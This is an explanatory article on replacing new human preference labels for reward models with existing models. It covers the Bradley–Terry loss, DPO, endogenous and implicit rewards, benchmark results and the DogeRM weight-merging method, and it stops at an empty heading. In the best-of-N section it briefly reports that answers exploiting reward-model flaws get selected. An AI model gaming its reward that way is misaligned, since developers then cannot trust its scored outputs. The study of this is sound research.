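# Using Existing Model Weights or Outputs in Place of New Human Preference Data for Reward Models

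## Reward models, preference labels and their possible substitutes

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher the more people would prefer that answer. Developers use these scores to train language models, because people cannot grade every answer a model writes during training, and to pick the best of several answers.

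The standard way to train a reward model relies on human labels. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers fit the reward model to many thousands of these labels. Collecting them takes time and money, especially in fields like medicine or law, where judging the answers may require a specialist. Developers have therefore turned to existing models. They use the weights (learned numbers) of models that others have trained, the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, and the answers and judgments that a model produces on request. How far any of these can replace new human labels depends on what the labels contribute.

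### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers build a reward model from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The network's last layer turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, which outputs one number. They keep the rest of the network, including whatever it has learned about grammar, chemistry or code.

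Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built a reward model of this kind for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They started from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that they had already fine-tuned on human-written example answers. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. The design has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built by adding a linear layer to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and training it for one pass through a set of human-labelled pairs.

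A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labels. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then adjusts the weights to lower the average, over all pairs, of the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer that the labeller chose and 1.0 to the other. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose as the labeller did. The loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the prediction drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 3 in favour of the chosen answer gives 95% and a loss of 0.05. Training therefore changes the model mostly in response to pairs that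 it still ranks in the wrong order or scores nearly equally.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and concludes that a raw score has no meaning as an absolute measure of quality. For example, scores of 102 and 101 for two responses give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, even if the amount differs between prompts. A replacement score therefore only has to get the differences between responses to the same prompt right.

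Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models the researchers trained on some groups of labellers predicted a held-out group's choices 70% of the time, compared with 72% for labellers in the training set. A substitute that matched human labels about 75% of the time would therefore agree with a labeller about as often as another labeller does.

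### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model in training) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm and penalized the policy for drifting from its starting point, to keep it from over-optimizing the reward model's score.

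In best-of-N, the developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without changing the policy's weights. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, varied N from 1 to 32. More samples raise the chance that a correct answer is among them, but also the chance of an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. On a set of coding problems, many reward models gave such answers the highest score, and past some point the selected answers got worse as N grew.

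A third method drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result about reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β. The best possible policy gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a constant for that prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

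where π is the answer's probability under the policy and π_ref its probability under the starting model. The prompt term cancels in the difference between two answers. What remains is a Bradley–Terry loss that contains only probabilities, and the policy can train on preference pairs directly. With β at 0.1, a policy that has made the chosen answer ten times likelier and the rejected one ten times less likely has a gap of 0.46, or a predicted preference of 61%. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). It saves the cost of training a reward model, but it needs the same labelled pairs.

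### Domain knowledge and preference

A preference label reflects both domain knowledge, which is needed to tell a correct proof from a faulty one, and people's preferences about an answer's length, its tone, and when the model should refuse. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a misconception that half of all people hold. A language model should be aware of the misconception, but people don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, knowing chemistry doesn't determine whether a chatbot should answer a question about poisons.

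Human labels vary in how much domain knowledge they reflect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A substitute could therefore, in principle, be more accurate than human labels on questions of fact. When a program can check the answer, as unit tests do for code, developers may not need a learned judge.

Some evidence suggests that a reward model gets different strengths from its base model and its preference data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a series of reward models while varying both. The base model had by far the larger effect on mathematics, where reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family strong in mathematics, beat reward models ten times their size built on Llama. One preference dataset helped with safety and with staying on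 topic, and another helped with factual accuracy. Skill in mathematics therefore seems to come mostly from the base model's weights, although preference data also affected factual accuracy, which is surely domain knowledge too. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get domain knowledge from an existing model.

Frick and colleagues tested reward models on human preference and correctness separately. The preference part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and a program can mark every answer right or wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the best reward model gave the right one the higher score only 69% of the time on average.

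### What the benchmarks measure

Most studies of substitutes report a simpler number, pairwise accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model scores each answer separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so random scores would be correct 50% of the time. The reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions in mathematics with faulty ones. In the safety section, the chosen answer refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that merely contain alarming words. The overall score therefore depends on both domain knowledge and preference, and a gain in the reasoning section alone is weak evidence that a reward model predicts people's preferences better.

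*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses subtler errors. In most categories, the same language model wrote both the right and wrong answers, so a reward model could not succeed by favouring the stronger writer. Each answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. Across the whole test, a reward model with 340 billion parameters reached 69.5% accuracy. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, even leading models fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

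The two benchmarks also give different results for DPO-trained models as scorers, so a ranking on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model scores. Lambert and colleagues found that these models varied more and generalized poorly to older preference test sets, whereas Liu and colleagues found that they outperformed comparable models with a scalar head.

Malik and colleagues' newer test is harder, because the reward model must pick one right answer from four, and guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. It also adds questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, for which a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally. For the factual questions, the test itself uses model judgments in place of human labels. Two language models judged each answer, and the researchers kept a label only where both agreed, then spot-checked the results.

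This kind of accuracy predicts performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-N performance. The score was only a rough guide to performance in PPO, where high-scoring reward models often failed to help a policy whose starting model differed from their own. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers one reason. Ranking accuracy treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, but different errors affect the policy differently during training.

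### Scarce labels, plentiful models

The case for reusing models is that preference data for a specialist domain are harder to get than fine-tuning data, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *DogeRM*. Most open preference datasets are general, and labels for a specialist domain require specialists. Fine-tuning data for such a domain are easier to find, and many finished domain models are free to download. Preference data are scarcer even though, as Rafailov and colleagues note, comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. This is probably because people have already produced worked solutions and computer code in bulk for other purposes, but hardly anyone writes down a comparison of two answers to the same question unless paid to.

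The supply of models is large. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public repository, reported more than 2 million public models, including over 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family as of March. By August it counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to the passage that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba's own figure, given in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), is above 300,000, so the total apparently depends on what counts as a derivative. None of these figures is a count of domain experts. Many derivatives are compressed copies, and about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. The usual ways of combining weights also require models with the same architecture, so candidates for merging will mostly come from the same family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*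 (2025) maps 1.86 million models as such trees, rooted in base models.

The idea of replacing human preference labels is almost as old as their use in chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human comparisons, and by 2020 other researchers had applied the method to text, mainly summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions of all kinds in March 2022. Later that year Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), they trained their reward model on harmlessness labels from a language model and helpfulness labels from people.

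Four substitutes have since drawn most of the attention, and each leaves some human input in place.

| Substitute | What it supplies | Human input that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | Domain knowledge from a fine-tuned model, added to an existing reward model | The preference data behind that reward model; a small validation set for choosing the merge weight λ |
| A model's own probabilities (endogenous reward) | A score for any answer, with no reward-model training | The human-written text the model learned from; any earlier preference data that shaped it |
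| Model-written answers | The two texts in a preference pair | Labels, or a human-designed rule for producing a worse answer on purpose |
| AI labels | The verdict on a pair | Written principles or a scoring guide; earlier preference data inside the LLM judge |

Of the substitutes, model-written answers depart least from existing practice, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers were already ranking model outputs. A bigger change is to let the way the answers are written also determine the preference label. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes training a reward model on deliberately contrasting pairs written by a language model.

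In practice, researchers combine these substitutes. Lin and colleagues trained the reward model for their merging experiments on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models both wrote and rated the answers, so the merged model falls under three rows of the table. Human preferences still influence the result indirectly, through the training of the models that rated the answers.

A model's own probabilities would be the cheapest source of reward data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a finding that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. The obvious difficulty is that a model that has learned to predict what people write will give a high probability to a popular error, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example of a common misconception.

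## What theory says about reading a reward from a model's own probabilities

The claim that a language model already contains a reward model comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*. They derived the endogenous reward from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an expert's behaviour to infer the reward the expert was pursuing.

### From token probabilities to a reward

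Li and colleagues treat writing as a series of choices in which the writer has the prompt and the text so far (the state, s) and picks the next token (the action, a). They assume an expert writer who collects a high total reward over the whole answer while keeping some variety in the choices. This expert picks each token with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). Q, the soft Q-function, is the token's reward plus the value of everything that could follow it. The temperature α sets how much variety the expert allows.

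A language model picks tokens by the same formula. Its last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(logit/α), usually with α = 1. Next-token training adjusts the logits to make the training text as likely as possible. Inverse soft Q-learning (Garg et al., 2021) adjusts Q to maximize the same likelihood, so a trained language model's logits are already a solution for Q.

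Q includes the value of later tokens, so recovering the reward for one token means subtracting that value. The formula for this is the inverse soft Bellman operator:

r(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}), where V(s) = α log Σ_a e^(Q(s,a)/α)

Here h counts the tokens and V is the value of a state. Because Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_h) equals α log π(a_h | s_h), the same reward can take the form

r(s_h, a_h) = α log π(a_h | s_h) + V(s_h) − V(s_{h+1})

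In the sum over a whole answer, each V after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value after the last token is fixed. What remains is

r(answer) = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The prompt term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so ranking answers by endogenous reward means ranking them by how likely the model is to write them.

### A worked example

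Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a model with α = 1 has the invented probabilities below. The last number in each list is the probability that the answer ends there.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Probability of the answer | Log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.18 | −1.71 | −0.86 |
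| Canberra, not Sydney | 0.40, 0.20, 0.25, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.0144 | −4.24 | −0.85 |

With α = 1, the Bradley–Terry prediction is one answer's probability divided by the sum of both answers' probabilities. It gives "Canberra" a 53% chance of beating "Sydney", and "Sydney" a 93% chance of beating "Canberra, not Sydney". The fuller correct answer scores lower than a wrong one because each extra token of text multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. Li and colleagues assume in their proofs that all answers are padded to the same length, but this doesn't remove the effect, because padding tokens have probability 1 and leave the answer's probability unchanged.

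*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that summed log-probabilities grow in magnitude with answer length, and that averaging per token rescales them. In the example, averaging scores the fuller correct answer slightly higher than "Sydney". But the derivation produces the sum, so the proofs don't cover the average.

Wording also affects the reward. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.2 and an equally good synonym 0.02, the answer with the rarer word scores 2.3 points lower, so the formula predicts that 91% of people would choose the more common wording.

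### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 limits how far the endogenous reward's predicted preferences can be from those of the expert's true reward. For any two answers to a prompt,

|P_true − P_endogenous| ≤ αHε / 2

where H is the length of the answers in tokens. The error ε is the largest gap, over all tokens and contexts, between the logarithm of the expert's probability and the logarithm of the model's. The proof is short. The log-probability of each answer can be off by at most Hε, and the curve σ never has a slope above 1/4.

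The condition on ε is very strict. With α = 1 and 100-token answers, guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points requires an ε of 0.002, so the model's probability for every token in every context must be within about 0.2% of the expert's. A single rare token can violate this condition. If the expert writes it one time in a million and the model one time in 100,000, ε is at least 2.3 and the limit is above 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The theorem supports the idea that a model closer to the expert is a better judge, but it doesn't give a useful limit for a real model.

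Theorem 2 bounds how far the total reward of two policies can fall below the expert's. One policy is the language model itself, and the other has been trained by reinforcement learning on the model's endogenous reward. The language model's shortfall is at most on the order of H²ε, because one bad token leads into unfamiliar text where further errors accumulate. The trained policy's shortfall is at most on the order of Hε. For H = 100 tokens, the bounds are 10,000ε and 100ε, ignoring constants. Because both are upper bounds, the smaller bound doesn't prove that the trained policy's actual shortfall is smaller.

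Li and colleagues also show that a second round of the process would gain nothing. The trained policy is already the best one for the first reward, so it would already maximize a reward extracted from it. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer, the policy with the highest expected reward always writes the single most likely answer. Training concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured and adds no new information about which answers are good.

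### The goals behind the text

Both theorems measure error against whatever reward the people who wrote the training text were pursuing. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among the result's assumptions that the training data must be near-optimal expert demonstrations.

How reasonable that is depends on the text. Contractors who write example answers for a chatbot are at least trying to produce what users want. Most pretraining text was written for other purposes. Someone replying to a question on a forum may want to amuse, to sell something or to win an argument, and a base model's probabilities reflect all of these aims. Many sincere authors can also make the same mistake.

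The mathematical equivalence holds whatever text a model was trained on, so it can't show that the assumption is true. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025), which credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, includes a proof that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". A model trained only on spam would also have an endogenous reward, and typical spam would score highly. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether an actual model's endogenous reward matches people's preferences.

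### Training a policy on its own probabilities

Li and colleagues tested the prediction of Theorem 2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics. They trained one copy as the policy and used a frozen copy to supply the reward. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the average score on five tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on the AIME 2024 competition (19.0 to 20.4) to 10.7 on the Minerva test (12.1 to 22.8). Li and colleagues describe these results as initial.

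This shows that the reward can be useful, but it is weak evidence that the reward identifies correct mathematics. Li and colleagues compared the trained policy only with the untrained model, not with a policy trained on another simple reward. In the example they print, the untrained model begins a sensible solution to a problem about a cubic equation, then starts writing Python code and making up its output. The trained policy solves the problem in a few lines. Training that only made the model's most likely behaviour more consistent could fix failures like this.

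The reward in the experiment also differed from the one in the theory. Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by 0.95 for every token before it, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. The first 100 tokens then carry more than 99% of the total weight, although solutions could be up to 1,024 tokens long. In a long solution, the final answer had almost no direct effect on the score. With this discount, the V terms in the sum also no longer cancel as they did in the derivation. Next-token prediction doesn't determine those terms, since adding the same number to all logits at one step changes V but not the probabilities.

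Li and colleagues warn that this kind of training could amplify a model's biases, because the model may reward itself for false or harmful text that fits the patterns it has learned. The formula behind DPO gives a sense of how strong this effect could be. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, the best policy raises that probability to the power 1 + 1/β, apart from a constant for the prompt. Li and colleagues set the penalty, β, to 0.01, which makes the power 101 for the undiscounted reward. In the example above, the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" would rise from 10:9 to about 42,000:1. A model that began with the two probabilities reversed would become just as certain of Sydney. To counter this, Li and colleagues suggest occasional corrections from people or rule-based checks.

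In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the derivation but argue that the reward measures statistical likelihood rather than sound deduction. Their method samples several solutions to a problem and keeps those that pass a check on the result. It then builds a consensus from these solutions, weighting each by its average log-probability per token, and penalizes the policy for departing from it. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above that of standard endogenous rewards, with tests in mathematics and medical dialogue. The gain probably depends heavily on the check, and if the check uses known correct answers, part of the gain comes from outside the model. Chen and colleagues also state that their added reward term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so the term can't by itself correct an endogenous reward that favours the wrong policies.

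### Scores on RM-Bench

Li and colleagues also measured how often the endogenous reward picks the better of two answers. They took the probabilities for RM-Bench from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and compared the results with published scores of trained reward models. They also prompted the same Qwen model to act as a judge and used its probability of "yes" as the score.

| Scorer | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Reported average |
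|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a yes/no judge | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward's lead of 0.1 points over the best trained model doesn't mean much, partly because the two averages appear to be of different kinds. The Skywork model's 70.1 is the plain mean of its four domain scores, while the endogenous reward's 70.2 is close to a mean weighted by the number of test prompts in each domain. The endogenous reward leads by 71.5 to 70.1 if both use plain means, but trails by about 70.3 to 72.1 if both use weighted means. Such a small lead could also easily depend on the token discount. Li and colleagues multiplied by 0.93 per token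 here, down to a floor of 0.03, but used 0.95 and no floor on another benchmark.

The endogenous reward beat the trained models by a wide margin in chat but trailed the Skywork model in the other three domains. The way Liu and colleagues built the test may explain this. For chat, they had a language model insert factual errors into a good answer, and a wrong word in an otherwise natural sentence tends to lower a text's probability. For mathematics and code, the right and wrong answers were both ordinary samples from the same model, so both probably read naturally. Chat is also the smallest domain, with 129 of the 1,327 prompts.

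Trained reward models have since scored much higher. Within a month, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported RM-Bench scores of 82.6 for an 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 and up to 96.0 for one built on Llama 3.1.

Li and colleagues also showed that a prompt can steer the endogenous reward. On a dataset whose preferences differ by field, an instruction to judge as an entertainment expert gave 72.1% accuracy on entertainment pairs but 30.4% on academic ones. An academic instruction gave 76.9% on the academic pairs. A developer could change the standard of judgment without retraining, but would need to know which standard to ask for. On Multifaceted-Bench, where the instructions describe individual users' tastes, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for the best prompted judge.

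### Preference data in the tested model

The RM-Bench scores come from a model that had already been trained on preference data. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen's developers first fine-tuned their chat models on more than a million examples, then ran DPO on about 150,000 preference pairs. Most of the labels for those pairs presumably came from automatic tests and answer matching, with both human and automated review. Finally, the developers trained a reward model on pairs that people and automated systems had labelled for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias, and used it for reinforcement learning.

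This weakens the claim in two ways. The proof covers models trained by next-token prediction, but DPO and reinforcement learning had since changed this model's weights. More importantly, those steps put preferences into the probabilities used as the score. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty adds r/β to an answer's log-probability, up to a constant for the prompt. The chat model's endogenous reward therefore includes some of what the trained reward model had learned. The high safety score, for instance, may largely reflect Qwen's training on when to refuse.

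A developer who downloads the model still needs no new labels to use the method. But the RM-Bench result can't show that pretraining alone produces a good judge. Running the same test on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training. The mathematics experiment is better evidence on this point because it started from a base model.

### Implicit rewards from probability ratios

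A model trained with DPO also provides an implicit reward for an answer, β log(π / π_ref), which is the DPO formula without the prompt term. Here π is the answer's probability under the trained model and π_ref is its probability under the starting model. Dividing by π_ref removes the advantage that short or commonly worded answers had from the start. Suppose that DPO halves the probability of "Canberra" in the earlier example, from 0.20 to 0.10, and triples that of "Canberra, not Sydney", from 0.0144 to 0.0432. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.07 and 0.11. The longer answer now scores higher, although the model is still more than twice as likely to write the short one. The method requires preference pairs for training and both models for scoring.

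Lambert and colleagues found that DPO-trained models became clearly worse at scoring without the starting model, π_ref, and that replacing it with a similar base model reduced accuracy to about chance. Leaving out π_ref turns the implicit reward into a plain log-probability, which matches the endogenous reward except for the prompt term. So for these models, most of the useful signal was in how training had changed the probabilities, not in the probabilities themselves.

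### Why a trained head often generalizes better

Several researchers, including Lin, Seto and colleagues in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that even with the ratio, implicit rewards generalize worse than a reward model with a scalar head. This is puzzling because the two kinds of reward model can share the same base model, training pairs and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap to implicit reward models relying more on the exact words in an answer.

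A scalar head computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising one answer's score usually raises the others' too. An implicit reward can rise only if particular tokens become more likely. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so other tokens, including synonyms, become less likely. Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward never does better than guessing on words absent from its training data.

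They then tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar head was right every time, but the implicit reward was right in only about 2% of cases, which means it nearly always ranked the rejected answer higher.

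The gap was smaller in more realistic tests with six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
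| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model when only the wording changed, but clearly better on mathematics and code after training on general chat. This may explain why benchmark results for DPO-trained scorers conflict, since they did well on RM-Bench, which consists largely of mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't know why implicit rewards do better on new subjects.

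Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because, as language models, they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained an implicit reward model and one with a scalar head to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These cycles are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model was 99.3% accurate on new examples, slightly above the scalar head's 98.0%, but it wrote no correct cycles.

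Another alternative to a scalar head is a language model trained to read two answers and name the better one. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that this model was less accurate than a scalar head on data like the training set, but more accurate on other data. Wang and colleagues then added a stage in which the model learns to write pairs of answers without any labels, because they argued that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model enough about how answers relate to prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the complete method beat a standard scalar head by 11.0 points on RewardBench, but it still needed labelled preference pairs for its final stage.

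## Benchmark tests of merging fine-tuned models into reward models

Model merging adds knowledge from a fine-tuned model to an existing reward model by arithmetic on their weights. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called DogeRM. Other researchers had averaged several reward models, mainly for robustness, but each of those models needs preference data. DogeRM needs one general reward model, one domain model, and a small set of labelled examples for choosing how much of each to use.

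### How the merge works

Both models have an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of transformer layers, which do most of the computation, and an output layer. In the transformer layers, DogeRM takes a weighted average of the two weights in each position:

θ_merged = λ θ_domain + (1 − λ) θ_reward

If a weight is 0.80 in the reward model and 0.20 in the domain model, and λ is 0.35, the merged weight is 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.59. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a computer repeats this calculation about 7 billion times, which takes minutes.

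Fine-tuning sometimes adds tokens to the vocabulary, so the two models' embedding tables may not match. DogeRM averages the embeddings of tokens that both models have, using the same λ, and copies the embedding of any token that only one model has. It keeps the reward model's scalar head and discards the domain model's output layer because the merged model has to produce a score.

The two models must come from the same base model. If their architectures differ, many weights have no counterpart to average with. Even if the architectures match, a network's internal units have no natural order, so separately trained networks can use the same unit for different purposes. One network might use its first unit to detect negative numbers and its second to detect units of measurement, while another does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging them gives two units that each partly detect both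 things. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so two models fine-tuned from the same base still use the same units for roughly the same purposes. The scalar head was also trained on the reward model's internal representation, so it works on the merged model only if the merged model's representation remains similar.

### Results in mathematics and code

Lin and colleagues trained their reward model on Llama 2 7B and merged it with two public mathematics models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH. They trained the code model themselves because they couldn't find a public one with enough detail about its training. For best-of-16, a Llama 2 chat model generated 16 answers to each problem in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) or MBPP (beginners' Python exercises), and the reward model picked one. The table shows accuracy in per cent with λ at 0.35.

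| Reward model | RewardBench maths | RewardBench code | Chat-Hard | Safety | GSM8K, best-of-16 | MBPP, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unmerged | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 | 17.2 |
| + MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 | – |
| + MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 | – |
| + code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – | 17.2 |

A gain of 17 points in mathematics is large for a method that involves no training. But RewardBench's mathematics pairs compare a reference solution with a wrong one by GPT-4, so the right and wrong answers also differ in style. A model trained on thousands of worked solutions may simply give higher scores to text that looks like one. The gain of about 5 points on GSM8K is better evidence, since one model wrote all 16 answers. Even this test was similar to MetaMath's training data, because some of its training questions were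 rewritten GSM8K problems, though not those in the test set.

A second merge suggests that style matters a lot. Lin and colleagues merged a public reward model based on Mistral 7B with MAmmoTH2-Plus, another mathematics model. Accuracy on RewardBench mathematics rose from 55.0% to 85.0%, but best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Before the merge, the reward model was close to chance on RewardBench mathematics, yet it was right on 87.5% of the mathematics pairs in Auto-J Eval, a benchmark with GPT-4 labels. So the merge probably fixed a specific problem with RewardBench's pairs rather than a general weakness in mathematics.

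The MBPP result is weak evidence for or against merging. Lin and colleagues attribute the flat score to a low ceiling, because few of the 16 samples were correct. They also sampled at temperature 0.1, compared with 1.0 for GSM8K, so the 16 programs are nearly identical and a reward model has little to choose between.

It is also unclear whether the added knowledge is specific to each model's domain. Lin and colleagues conclude that mathematics models help most with mathematics and the code model most with code. Code results on Auto-J Eval fit this, since the code model raised accuracy from 76.2% to 82.1% and the mathematics models raised it to 79.8%. On RewardBench, however, MetaMath improved code more than the code model did. Some of the gain may come from general practice in careful reasoning. In one pair that the merge corrected, the task is to calculate how many bucket trips it takes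 to empty several wells, and the wrong program rounds down instead of up. The merged model misjudged four other coding pairs that had been judged correctly before the merge, including one about the derivative of a polynomial.

Merging both a mathematics model and a code model into the reward model worked about as well as merging only one. With weights of 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the code model and 0.6 for the reward model, the merged model scored 85.2% in mathematics and 83.0% in code on RewardBench.

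The losses were smaller than the gains but fairly consistent. Accuracy on Chat-Hard, which includes pairs designed to fool language-model judges, fell by 2 to 3 points in all three Llama merges, and accuracy on safety fell by about 1. The Mistral merge improved on Chat-Hard but also lost accuracy on safety. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety and reasoning compete, citing another group's finding that a reward model does better on reasoning when trained without safety data. However, their Llama reward model was a poor test of whether merging harms safety, because its safety score before merging was 44.6%, already worse than guessing.

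### Choosing the merge weight

Lin and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped at high values, which would be expected because at λ = 1 the transformer layers come entirely from the domain model, and the scalar head was never trained with them. The recommended range comes from the same benchmark as the main results, so those results can't confirm it independently. However, λ = 0.35 worked for every two-model merge they reported, so the method doesn't seem to require a precise value.

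The sweep also showed that merging changes the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. As λ increased, the gap grew and then shrank in mathematics, while in code it shrank throughout, even where accuracy improved. The size of the gap doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a developer might have to retune the training after a merge.

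Choosing λ requires some labelled examples from the domain, so a developer could instead fine-tune the reward model on those examples. Lin and colleagues tried this with Auto-J Eval's mathematics pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 84.4% to 90.2%, but it barely changed on RewardBench mathematics (68.2% to 68.7%) or GSM8K (35.3% to 35.2%), and merging did far better on both benchmarks.

The comparison was easy to win, though. The untuned scores on the Auto-J mathematics pairs (84.4%, 87.5% and 90.6%) match 27, 28 and 29 correct out of 32, so the set may contain only 32 pairs. One pass of fine-tuning in batches of eight would then make only four small updates to the model. The merged Llama models' gain on the set, from 84.4% to 87.5%, would also be a single pair. The experiment supports merging when a developer has a few dozen expert labels, but it doesn't show what happens with a few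 thousand.

### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

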